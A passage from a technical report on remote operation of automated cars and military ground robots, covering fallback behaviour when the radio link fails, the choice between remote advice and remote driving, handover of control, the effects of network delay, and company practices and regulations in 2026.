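distance without a driver = speed × time-out

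With a time-out of half a second, this is 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 6.7 metres at 30 mph.

A single time-out works badly on a poor link. In an account from Ukraine carried by both CEPA, a think tank, and Asia Times, a robot evacuating a wounded soldier lost its Starlink satellite connection every five metres, and the trip took two and a half hours. Two time-outs make sense, so that the vehicle slows after a brief gap, resumes if the link returns, and starts its full fallback only after a longer gap. The vehicle can also try another link first. CEPA describes a robot with 16 connection points that switches automatically to the best one.

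Many remote-driving systems respond to a lost link by braking to a standstill. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated how this could affect a car close behind. They took about 186,000 starting situations from recorded traffic on a straight urban road and modelled the following driver in two ways, one of which assumed full braking after a fixed reaction time. Any immediate, substantial braking to a standstill produced high collision rates. The following driver has no warning because nothing visible on the road explains the stop. The simulation shows that such crashes are plausible, but it does not estimate how often they would occur and leaves out steering.

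Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time to react but increases the distance in which the vehicle can hit something in front. From 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 12 metres, while one braking at 3 m/s² needs about 32. One proposal is the "free corridor", a path drawn on the operator's screen that the vehicle would follow to a stop if the link failed. The operator must always keep this path clear. Brettin and colleagues object that a long corridor may be impossible to keep clear near road works or parked cars, while a short one requires hard braking. A pedestrian can also step into the corridor after the link fails.

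Ordinary driver-assistance features cannot keep the vehicle safe on their own, because they are designed for a driver who is supervising. German rules for remote driving require a system for minimal risk manoeuvres that is separate from automatic emergency braking, but do not specify what it must be able to do.

An off-road robot can also drive back to the last place where it had a signal. This works best when an obstacle is blocking the radio. Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician writing for the Modern War Institute, recalls that losing line of sight around buildings and ditches was his team's most common cause of mission failure in Afghanistan. Reversing a few metres out of a ditch may well restore such a link. Reversing is less likely to help against a jammer that covers the whole area. The robot may also have lost satellite positioning, and would then have to retrace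 its path using wheel counts, motion sensors and landmarks.

### Autonomy as the backup driver

In Ukraine, the usual roles of person and software are reversed, with a person still driving most military ground robots remotely. Jamming, weather or terrain can break the radio link (RAND, *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, 2026, for both points). A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, but it limits the robot's range, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. Land robots are harder to jam than aerial drones (Kirichenko, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, 2026), but terrain, buildings and tree lines constantly interfere with their signals, as the defence ministry adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*.

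Robots that lose their video link can stop in dangerous places and never come back, according to an operator from Ukraine's Achilles brigade in LB.ua's *Українські військові випробували НРК з автономним керуванням ШІ під час бойової операції* (2026). The consequences are worse when the robot is carrying a casualty. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes the risk of a stranded robot leaving a wounded soldier exposed to drones.

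The brigade was testing AI KIT, a module from the Ukrainian company Tencore that detects when the operator's signal is lost and takes over, following preset rules. InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026) reports that the robot can then continue along its route or return to base. Off road, the module looks for existing tracks or ruts, judges whether the robot can get through, and estimates the size of obstacles such as fallen trees, according to UNIAN's *В Україні вперше у світі НРК виконав місію під керуванням штучного інтелекту*. It also has set instructions for when the robot cannot continue, and a thermal camera for the dark.

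Tencore's engineers have had to adapt the module to the seasons. LB.ua's *Tencore готує до серійного виробництва модулі AI KIT для автономного керування НРК* (2026) describes how they first trained it to distinguish ruts in snow from open ground, then moved on to forest tracks and broken roads in spring. This is the same kind of distribution shift as on the hurricane street, but it recurs every year. A backup driving system trained only in winter could fail in spring while no operator is able to correct it.

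By November 2026, Tencore had delivered more than 20 of the modules and was preparing 210 more. In December it made the module standard on its new TerMIT 2.0 robots, according to LB.ua's *Tencore інтегрує модулі AI KIT у базову комплектацію всіх нових НРК TerMIT* (2026). That shows demand, but there is little public evidence of how well the module performs. The Achilles mission in August followed a 17-hour route, and Tencore has not published how much of it the robot drove without a link, or how many robots the module has saved.

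A robot from another Ukrainian unit, the Lava regiment, drove 93% of a 20-kilometre mission route by itself, and a person took over for one stretch of 1.4 kilometres, according to UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission*. A later UA.News report, *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*, does not mention the takeover and describes nearly 20 kilometres without intervention. The regiment had scanned the route with a laser beforehand, so the mission tested driving on a known route more than coping with unforeseen conditions.

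A far less capable backup than this can still be useful. TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* describes a module that lets a robot drive 100 metres without a link or satellite positioning. That may be enough to get out from behind a building or away from a spot that drones are watching.

### Teleoperation cannot be the last resort

Many designs for automated vehicles rely on teleoperation for whatever the software cannot handle, but problems on the road and problems with the link to the operator often have the same cause. A hurricane that covers a street in mud may also bring down phone masts, and a power cut like the one in San Francisco in December 2025 can halt many cars at once. Suppose a link works 99% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time in the places where vehicles get stuck. A designer who relies on the overall figure will expect 1 in 100 calls for help to fail, when about 30 in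 100 will.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) shows how a car can end up with no valid fallback. An automated car reaches a construction site outside its design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it in. If the link then fails, the operator can no longer control the car, and the car's own software was not designed to drive there. The car might brake as hard as it can, or hit a worker.

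They propose that operators should take control of a vehicle only where an onboard system could still bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition alone. The safety case then depends on a function that engineers can test rather than on a mobile network that nobody can guarantee. The onboard system only has to stop safely inside the construction site, not drive through it. This is easier, but the system must still recognise cones and workers. The drawback is that operators may not be allowed to help in some of the places where vehicles need them most.

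The connection also limits what a vehicle can learn from teleoperation. A remote operator can only demonstrate driving where the connection works, so a vehicle trained on those recordings will have the fewest examples from the places where it must operate alone. Someone may have to drive it there from close by or on board to provide the missing examples.

The defaults below follow from these cases. A builder would still have to set the speeds, time-outs and distances for a particular vehicle.

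| Situation | Road vehicle | Off-road robot |
|---|---|---|
| Software unsure, link working | Slow down, pull over if the space is clearly free, and call | Stop short of the doubtful ground or back out, and call |
| Possible contact with a person | Stop, and stay until someone has checked around and under the vehicle | The same |
| Stopped in a dangerous place | Limp to a shoulder or exit if the health check passes and the way is clear; otherwise stay and alert the police | Back out or limp to cover |
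| Link lost while software drives | Continue inside the design domain, avoiding places likely to need help | Continue along the route |
| Link lost while a person drives | Pull over if onboard sensing allows; otherwise brake moderately within the free corridor | Wait briefly, then return to the last signal; if the way back is blocked or exposed, continue by preset rules |
| No acceptable fallback in this place | Do not let an operator drive there | Send the robot only if its loss is acceptable, and never with a casualty aboard |

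## Choosing between advice and remote driving, and handing over control

When an operator answers a call, the vehicle has usually stopped, and the operator has to decide how much of the driving to take on. A sensible default is to give the smallest input that solves the problem. The vehicle's software can then keep checking for collisions with its own sensors, which is useful because the operator's view is slightly delayed. This default fails when the software has misread the scene, because its collision checks then rely on the same mistake.

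### From a single answer to full control

| Form of help | What the operator needs | Who checks for collisions | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | A few images or a short clip; a delay of seconds is tolerable | The software | Ambiguous scenes: is this lane closed, is that lorry parked or waiting? |
| Approving a manoeuvre | Live video with the software's proposed path drawn over it | The software, except for anything the operator tells it to disregard | The vehicle has a workable plan but lacks permission or confidence |
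| Placing waypoints or drawing a path | The same, plus a map or overhead view accurate enough to draw on | Usually the software; mainly the operator if the vehicle follows the path exactly | The planner has not considered the right route, for example around road works |
| Direct driving | Continuous video on all sides, speed, steering angle and sound, over a fast and steady link | Mainly the operator, with whatever automatic braking still works | The planner has failed, the vehicle is stuck, or it must react to traffic from moment to moment |

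Every form of remote help except direct driving needs software that can still plan and steer where the vehicle has stopped. On the hurricane street, an operator could tell the robot that the brown surface is road under mud, approve a slow crossing, or place waypoints along the firmer edge. None of this helps much once the wheels are spinning. Rocking the robot free takes small, quick changes of throttle and direction, which a person would probably have to make directly.

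Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, uses only the lighter forms of remote help. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the company's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, and gives an unusual road closure as a typical case. Senator Markey's report drew on seven company letters, including this one. Motional's letter describes how approval works in a robotaxi. In its example, the car meets odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends an agent its proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked area.

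In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Problems that an operator can solve by approving a path may be among the first that software learns to solve alone. But Motional does not give the total number of interactions, so it is unclear whether that number fell too.

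A command such as "Bypass from Left" falls between approving a plan and drawing one. The operator picks the manoeuvre and the software works out the path. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, built an interface around such commands. They would let the operator overrule the car when it is stopped by a logical constraint, such as a solid line it may not cross or a shadow misidentified as an object, but would let the car refuse a command when there is a physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle.

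The rule is reasonable but hard to implement. A car that mistakes a shadow for an object will classify it as a physical obstacle, so the software cannot determine which half of the rule applies. The builder has to decide in advance which detections an operator may overrule. One option is to let the operator overrule detections made only by the camera, but not those confirmed by the laser scanner or radar.

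### One handover, step by step

Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, simulated a complete handover. A car on a one-lane road stops because its perception software has classified smoke from a manhole cover as an obstacle. The simulation had no participants, so its timings illustrate the sequence but don't show how fast operators work. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, describe the steps for other kinds of help. They asked nine teleoperation experts to lay out the process, five for remote driving and four for remote assistance.

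The car stops 6 seconds into the simulation and requests help after 25 seconds at a standstill. The rule for requesting help is part of an arbitration graph, a hierarchy of possible behaviours such as "follow lane". Each behaviour has one condition for starting and another for continuing, and a component called an arbitrator picks among the behaviours whose conditions are currently met. Le Large and colleagues added teleoperation as one more behaviour and ranked it above the rest, so they did not have to modify the car's existing planner.

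In a large fleet, software also has to route each request. According to Waymo's letter, its system matches each request with an available agent who is certified for that type of task. Waymo's cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Requests therefore need to expire, or an agent may send advice about a junction that the car has already left.

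Next, the operator's station connects to the vehicle. For direct driving, this is when to test the link, because a weak connection is much easier to deal with before anyone depends on it. Tesla's letter lists connection quality and vehicle health among the checks its system makes before accepting commands.

The operator then assesses the scene, usually without knowing what led up to it. They need to know why the vehicle requested help, which mode it is in and what surrounds it. In the simulation, the operator sees the camera video, the car's model of its surroundings and the limits on its planner, and concludes that the car can safely drive through the smoke.

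The operator gives advice in the form of a new limit. The car's planner measures progress as distance along the lane and must obey the rule

distance along the lane ≤ stop limit

Because of the smoke, the stop limit is just in front of the manhole. At 57 seconds the operator moves it past the manhole. The planner computes a path to the new limit and proposes it to the operator, who approves it at 61 seconds. If the path had looked wrong, the operator would have had to change the limits again.

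Another scenario has a concrete barrier lying in the lane, with solid lane markings on both sides. Here the operator changes the sideways limits. The planner treats the car as a chain of circles of radius R and keeps its centre inside

right edge + R ≤ sideways position ≤ left edge − R

Suppose a lane is 3.5 metres wide and R is 1 metre. The car's centre can then move 0.75 metres to either side of the middle. If the operator marks a 2-metre shoulder on the right as drivable, the centre can move up to 2.75 metres to the right, which may be enough to pass the barrier. The operator only widens the area the planner may use and does not steer the car.

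Remote driving requires a transfer of control. In the process that Wolf and Diermeyer's experts described, the vehicle first reaches a safe state. The operator then takes over and selects one of the control methods the vehicle offers. The vehicle follows the operator's commands only after it approves this choice, and it continues to monitor the commands and may intervene.

The operator continuously supervises the simulated car as it drives through the smoke, because the car is outside its design domain. The operator can stop it at any time. The station also keeps repeating the approval signal as a precaution against connection errors, and a builder could make the car stop if the signal stops.

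The operator now does more of the safety work than the word "assistance" suggests, because the planner has permission to drive through something it still classifies as an obstacle. If a pedestrian walked into the smoke, the operator might be the only one checking for a collision there. Such a permission should cover one object, apply only at low speed and expire quickly. Le Large and colleagues leave to future work how a car should handle surroundings that change after the operator's input.

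The operator returns control at 78 seconds, which is 47 seconds after the request. The experts would have the operator keep watching for a while before disconnecting from the vehicle.

### Before control returns

Getting past an obstacle is not enough for a car to take back control. In the road-works simulation by Colley and colleagues, a car had to travel 600 metres before its request was resolved, but it could detect only about 200 metres ahead. A car that took back control at the first clear stretch between two sets of cones would soon need help again.

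For a builder, these conditions seem to be the minimum:

- The vehicle is back inside its design domain.
- Its software has a valid path from where it now stands, without the temporary permissions that the operator gave.
- Its sensors and its estimate of its own position pass their checks.
- It is stationary, or moving in a way that remains safe if the software declines to take over.
- The operator has released control, the software has accepted it, and the operator's screen shows who is driving.

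The valid-path condition is easy to overlook. In the arbitration-graph design, the ordinary lane-following behaviour proposes its own path once the car has passed the obstacle, and the operator looks at that path before handing back control. This is a good test because the path shows what the car is planned to do next. Wolf and Diermeyer's experts added that the vehicle should check its own confidence, and one of them stressed that it must also signal to the operator when self-driving is available again.

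Experts differed on whether control should return to the car automatically. One expert who worked on remote assistance suggested including the handover point in the planned path, so that the car would resume driving itself when it got there. Le Large and colleagues require the operator to release control explicitly. Automatic return seems fine when the operator has only placed a few waypoints that rejoin the original route. An explicit release is safer after the operator has overruled a detection or allowed the car to use the shoulder, because someone should confirm that the exception is over.

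Confusion about who is driving is dangerous because it can leave nobody in control, for example if the operator lets go while the software is still waiting for commands. The nine experts rated a display showing who is in control as close to essential during both transfers. The display also has to be unambiguous. One of the experienced participants in Tener and Lanir's study thought control was passing to the passenger.

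### What people could do with the interfaces

In three studies from 2025, people tried such interfaces using simulations or click-through images, so the results are better evidence about ease of use than about safety.

Colley and colleagues recruited 23 people with no experience of remote operation. Each handled 30 requests from simulated cars approaching road works. The requests came in batches of one to four, and participants had two minutes for each batch. They used a mouse to choose one of the car's suggested paths, place waypoints or draw a path.

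| Method | Fewest inputs per car at normal zoom | Usability (out of 100, higher is better) | Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 3 | 82 | 6.1 |
| Placing waypoints | 7 | 65 | 8.0 |
| Drawing a path | 10 | 58 | 9.7 |

Participants also missed the most requests when they had to draw paths, and the gap became much wider with four cars at once. They kept the cars closest to the middle of a lane when they chose from suggested paths. Choosing a path also had the best satisfaction score in the results, where a lower score means greater satisfaction. The paper's abstract reports lower satisfaction with that method, which appears to be a misreading of the scale.

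The comparison favours suggested paths by assuming that the car can still work out suitable routes through the road works and is stopped only by low confidence or a lack of permission. A car that has misread the cones may offer three bad routes, and the operator will then need to set waypoints or draw a path. The simulation also had no link delay. The result still suggests a useful design, in which the operator chooses among the planner's routes when they are reasonable and draws a path when they are not.

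Tener and Lanir tested their commands on 14 experts, 12 of whom had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles. In sessions averaging 90 minutes, the participants clicked through a prototype of 175 screens. They had to get a car past a police roadblock, into heavy traffic at a junction and around a static obstacle such as a fallen tree. All but one thought guiding a car with commands was realistic and desirable. One participant estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten, with the rest needing manual driving.

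The main exception was the junction, where four participants preferred a steering wheel and pedals. One said they would want to swerve at once if a motorcycle entered the junction. Several also found the command "Progress Slowly" unclear, and a misunderstanding at a junction could put the car in front of a bus. The command did not specify whether the car would move a fixed distance or continue until told to stop.

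The preference for a wheel is plausible, but this prototype could not test it. It used still images, so participants could not judge how fast other vehicles were moving, which is the main thing to judge when merging. No one drove with a wheel for comparison, either. The interface scored 2.8 for overall usability on a scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst, almost the same as the benchmark from earlier studies of other systems. Its information quality scored 3.5, worse than the benchmark of 3.0.

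The information an operator needs depends partly on whether they are driving remotely or giving assistance. Wolf and Diermeyer had their nine experts rate 57 items from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary) at each stage of a handover. Everyone rated speed and camera video as necessary while the operator is helping. For remote driving, the experts also gave a 2 to steering angle, hazard lights and sound from the cabin. For assistance, those items averaged 1.5, 1 and 0.75. Maps and route information mattered more for assistance. With only four or five experts in each group, small differences mean little, but the pattern makes sense because remote drivers steer the vehicle themselves, whereas assistance can involve choosing a route.

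Wolf and Diermeyer had 36 people guide a car about 50 metres through photographs of an American neighbourhood by clicking on the road. One display showed the same items throughout, and the other showed fewer while the car drove itself and added the rest when the operator had to help. Participants took an average of 65 seconds with the changing display and 77 with the constant one. They rated the changing display's usability at 77 out of 100, compared with 69 for the constant one, but misclicked slightly more often with it, 14 times rather than 10. Everyone used the constant display first and then repeated the same scenario with the changing one, so practice could account for much of the faster time and perhaps some of the higher rating.

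### What the companies allow in 2026

The American companies that limit their remote staff to advice all let the software reject it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes this arrangement, and the letters from May Mobility, Zoox, Motional, Nuro and Aurora describe much the same one. At May Mobility, for instance, agents suggest or approve choices that may take a car outside its pre-approved behaviour, and the software can reject, adjust or delay those choices.

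Waymo's US team has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, and it travels a short distance at a fixed steering angle until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, but its effect on the vehicle is closer to driving than to advice. As of 17 February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

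Tesla allows its operators to do more. According to its letter of 26 March, they can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination or waypoints, and reboot its systems. They may drive the car only as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, to move it out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or field worker. The letter is slightly inconsistent about when they can take over, with one passage permitting it at 2 mph or less and another only from a standstill.

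The letter also seems to conflict with earlier testimony. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* quotes Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, who told a Senate hearing in February that the driving controls are in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". He was talking about security and may have meant that intruders cannot reach the controls. Tesla's software also has to grant an operator direct access. Taken literally, however, his statement is hard to reconcile with an operator in Austin or Palo Alto driving the car.

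The evidence on Chinese operators is much weaker. In its letter, Waymo contrasts its own practice with that of "other U.S. and Chinese companies", which implies that some Chinese companies use teleoperation. But Waymo competes with these companies, names none of them in that passage, and gives no speeds or circumstances. Its remark is a good reason to ask a Chinese operator about remote driving, but it doesn't show that the whole Chinese industry works this way.

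### The case for advice and the case for driving

When remote staff only give advice, the vehicle's software is always the driver. Aurora requires that a truck's safety not suffer if nobody responds to it, and the truck can pull off the freeway by itself. Aurora's staff also cannot control the steering, brakes or accelerator remotely, and the company argues that this keeps outsiders from controlling them too. A builder who adds remote driving has to protect that extra route into the vehicle.

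The software can also catch changes that the operator has not seen. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But the software protects only against what it can recognise as wrong. Senator Edward J. Markey's office doubts the companies' assurances, citing the case of the stopped school bus. The Waymo car's software could have rejected the agent's wrong answer, but the car drove past the bus.

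Advice may not always save time. Waymo's agents typically spend seconds on a request and then return to a shared pool, but the operator in the manhole simulation has to watch until the car is back on ordinary road. The difference is who is responsible for safety during the manoeuvre. The operator can leave if the car can drive safely once it has an answer, but someone has to stay if the answer takes the car outside its design domain. Tener and Lanir acknowledge that it is still unclear how much time their commands would save, because the operator must monitor the car after giving one.

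Remote driving is most useful when a car can still drive and has a working link to the operator, but its software can't find an acceptable path. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stood unresponsive after a shooting while bystanders pleaded with it to move. A police officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists, got into the front seat about 30 seconds later, and needed almost another minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode took less than three minutes. That is quick for a roadside recovery but slow near a shooting, and it kept the officer from other work.

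A remote driver might have cleared the way sooner, but only if they could connect quickly and see well enough to drive among frightened people. Even at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car could have injured someone. The argument for remote driving is stronger for a military robot, because there may be no officer nearby to climb in, the robot may have no driver's seat, and anyone who walks out to recover it could be killed.

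Tener and Lanir propose a station with a steering wheel, pedals and a tablet for commands, so that an operator can switch between driving and giving commands. For a robotaxi, the most defensible arrangement is probably for the operator to give advice in nearly all cases, and to drive remotely only to move the car out of a dangerous position, slowly and from a standstill. Tesla and Waymo started with opposite approaches and have both ended up close to this arrangement. An off-road robot needs full remote driving more often, because it is more likely to meet ground its planner cannot handle.

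### German and Californian rules

German law treats a person who steers a vehicle remotely as its driver. The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) permits remote driving as an exception to ordinary traffic law. It took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial with a single national framework for approvals (CMS, *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*). A separate ordinance covers level 4 vehicles, according to *Teleoperated driving*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. A company that advises its cars and occasionally drives them remotely may therefore have to satisfy both ordinances.

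California covers both roles in one set of regulations, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the regulations set licence and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants. According to Nuro's letter of 3 March, the DMV was already reviewing individual assistants based in California and adding them to the company's permits.

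The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Senator Edward J. Markey's office published its report. The office has asked the national road safety regulator to investigate, and the senator is working on legislation.

Responsibility is hard to assign when the operator and the software share a decision. Tener and Lanir give the example of an operator who lets a car cross a solid line to get around an animal. If the car then crashes, the operator will have permitted the illegal crossing, but the software will have chosen the path and speed. Investigators would need to know what the operator saw and approved, which checks that approval switched off, and whether the operator or the software had control at each moment. The vehicle and the operator's station should record all of this against the same clock.

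## Delay, poor information and mistakes by remote operators

A remote operator sees the scene slightly late, and the vehicle receives the operator's response later still. The operator also has less information than a person in the driver's seat and will sometimes misjudge what is on the screen. A faster link shortens the delay but does little to fix the other two problems.

### From the camera to the wheels

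The delay starts inside the vehicle. A camera has to capture a frame and an encoder has to compress it before the network can carry it to the operator's station, which decodes and displays it. The operator then notices something, decides what to do and moves a hand or foot. Finally, the command travels back to the vehicle. Until it arrives, the vehicle carries on as before:

distance before the command takes effect = speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay)

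Motional told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that information takes 300 milliseconds to get from its cars to its staff and 80 milliseconds to get back. Motional's staff only advise, but these figures can be used to estimate the stopping distance if an operator were driving over such a link. With an assumed reaction time of 1 second, the total delay is 1.38 seconds. At 10 mph (4.47 metres per second), the car travels about 6.2 metres in that time. Braking at 3 m/s² adds another 3.3 metres, so the operator needs about 9.5 metres of clear road. During the 1.38-second delay, a pedestrian walking at an ordinary pace can cover almost 2 metres, which is more than half a lane.

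The link delay accounts for only 1.7 of the 6.2 metres. The other 4.5 come from the operator's reaction time, which a driver in the car would also need. Halving the link delay would therefore save less than a metre in a simple emergency stop at low speed.

The formula leaves out the time the steering or brakes take to respond, which can be substantial. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared an operator's steering inputs with the response of a real car over about 250 seconds of driving. The combined delay from the network and the steering system was usually small but reached 750 milliseconds. With that delay instead of Motional's 80 milliseconds, the car in the example would travel 9.2 metres before it responded. The paper describes its system as safe below 20 km/h, but bases this on the steering record rather than a safety test.

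### Why delay harms driving more than advice

Steering consists of many small corrections, each based on the result of the last. Suppose the car drifts left and the operator turns the wheel to the right. For the next 0.4 seconds the screen still shows the car drifting, so the operator turns further. By the time the screen shows the effect, the car is heading too far right. The next correction is also late, and the car starts to weave. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* adds that delay makes operators misjudge the car's position and heading, especially on curves, and that such problems persist even at delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds.

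Advice doesn't set off this cycle, because the vehicle's software makes the corrections on board. Advice such as "that lane is closed" is usually just as useful half a second later. Delay makes advice dangerous only if the scene changes in the meantime and the software fails to notice. Answers about things that change quickly, such as whether a police officer is waving the car forward, can go out of date in this way.

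Prakash, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Reference-Pose Tracking for Delay-Robust Vehicle Teleoperation*, tested what happens when the corrections move into the car but a person keeps steering. Four drivers took a small electric car around a track with a bend, a double lane change and a slalom at 10 km/h. Over public 5G, the average delay was 173 milliseconds for video and 33 for commands. In one mode the car received the operator's steering directly. In another, the operator's station converted each steering input into a target position and heading for the car, about 30 times a second, and a controller in the car worked out how to reach it. The station placed the target at

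look-ahead distance = speed × (0.8 seconds + round-trip delay)

At 10 km/h this is about 2.8 metres. The car covers nearly 0.6 metres of that while the signals are in transit, so the target is still 0.8 seconds ahead when the car receives it.

Sending targets reduced the car's deviation from the centre of the track by up to 66%. A third mode, which showed operators the car's position as predicted by a model of the car, did not significantly improve on direct steering. Everyone drove the modes in the same order, with targets last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. Prakash and colleagues argue that practice should then have helped the prediction mode too, since it came second. This is a fair point, but only four drivers took part, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

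The drivers thought it unsafe to try 13 km/h (about 8 mph) with either of the other two modes. Tesla's operators may drive faster than that, at 10 mph. A slalom is much harder than slowly moving a stranded car to the kerb, but the comparison suggests that a low speed limit alone does not make direct steering easy.

*Learning from Disengagements* (2025) examined 183 occasions on real streets when a safety driver in the car had to correct a remote driver. In 41 of them, the car was about to leave its lane. Almost three quarters of those happened at 12 mph or less, often at intersections or during turns. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how much driving was done at each speed. Poor visibility or lack of skill may also have been as much the cause as delay.

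### How much delay is too much?

The senator's office warns that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and colleagues that compared delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that 150 milliseconds did no significant harm, while the effect of 300 depended on the task. The longer delay clearly made driving worse in difficult tasks, such as a course marked by pylons, but people could often tolerate it in simpler or slower ones.

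In two newer experiments, people also had trouble at delays of around 300 milliseconds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked 10 people to steer a simulated robot with a joystick while its commands arrived up to 500 milliseconds late. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and still strayed further from the route. Both effects first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, so people may have been working harder before their driving suffered. The paper suggests a maximum allowable delay of 400 milliseconds. This seems high, because by then participants could no longer compensate, and their accuracy had already dropped at 300.

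For *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System* (2025), Lim, Hwang and colleagues had 20 people drive a simulated double lane change between cones. Each person did five runs at each of seven delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds. Lim and colleagues set the delay limit at 300 milliseconds, mainly because collisions with cones rose beyond that. But in their pairwise comparison, tracking error was significantly worse than with no delay only at 500 milliseconds and above.

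Lim and colleagues' participants also went faster at long delays, whereas Chen's slowed down. Lim and colleagues interpret this as participants putting arrival ahead of safety. The size of the effect is unclear, because the reported average time for all participants at 900 milliseconds is 3.4 seconds, while the averages for the three groups that make up the sample are all above 5 seconds. If the group figures are right, people at 900 milliseconds took about as long as people with no delay. Either way, builders can't count on operators to slow down when the link gets worse, so they should make the vehicle enforce a lower speed.

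The thresholds are hard to compare because researchers often count only the delay they add. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues measured their simulator and found a delay of about 413 milliseconds before they added any. They then had 25 people complete five drives each. In four of the drives they added 100 or 300 milliseconds, combining each delay with better or worse video. The total delay in those drives was about 500 to 700 milliseconds, beyond most of the limits above. Workload increased, but performance suffered only modestly. With 300 milliseconds added, people drove at practically the same speed as in the best condition if they had the better video, but not if they had the worse video. Since even the best condition had 413 milliseconds of delay, the experiment can't show how that delay affected driving.

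People adapt to delay, which may hide how quickly control gets harder as the delay grows. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) replaced the human operator with an automatic lane-keeper and ran it 30 times at each of six delay settings. The lane-keeper's errors did not grow in proportion to the delay. Delaying commands made the system less stable and ended more runs early.

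The evidence for a universal limit of 300 milliseconds is therefore weak, although that is a reasonable point to start being cautious. A builder should measure the delay across the whole control loop on the actual vehicle, including the steering, and set a speed for each level of delay. Showing operators the current delay also helps. In the simulator study *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), people who noticed an unannounced change in delay seemed more frustrated.

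### The delays companies reported in 2026

| Company | One-way delay reported to the senator's office |
|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms (median) |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure |

Tesla's missing figure is the most important one, since its staff may drive a car remotely.

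The other figures are of little use for judging safety. A median does not measure how slow the slower half of transmissions gets, and May Mobility's worst case is at least three and a half times its usual delay. The companies did not report delays for the places where their vehicles get stuck, or how clear the picture was when it arrived. They also did not all measure the same thing. In its letter, Waymo defines its figure as the time needed to transmit a piece of information, excluding the time an agent takes to look and answer; the full exchange takes "a matter of seconds".

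This makes the difference in delay between Waymo's American and Philippine centres less alarming than the senator's office suggests. An extra 100 milliseconds each way adds 0.2 seconds to an exchange that already lasts several seconds. The extra delay would matter for remote driving, but no Waymo agent in the Philippines does anything close to that. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous, so neither it nor the companies can show whether 250 milliseconds is too slow for advice.

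### What the operator cannot perceive

An ordinary video image gives weak clues to depth, so a hole in the road can look like a shadow or a shallow puddle. The camera tilts with the vehicle, so without a visible horizon a robot close to tipping over may appear to be on level ground. The operator can't feel a wheel starting to slip or the surface turning soft. Without a microphone, they can't hear an approaching siren. Motional gives its agents the exterior cameras and sensors but no sound or pictures from the cabin. This protects passengers' privacy, but an agent can't hear a passenger shout that the car is about to hit something.

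Compressing the video removes more information. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite average mobile bandwidths of 3 to 8 megabits per second, which several cameras may have to share. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues in which heavy compression slowed people's reactions. With milder compression, people felt they were doing worse even though no drop in performance was measurable. On the hurricane street, fine texture might be the only visible difference between firm silt and deep mud, and compression tends to blur it.

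The vehicle can send some of the missing information, such as tilt, wheel slip and distances from the laser scanner, as numbers, which take far less bandwidth than video. Displaying these numbers at the station makes the screen busier, and the operator may have only seconds to read it.

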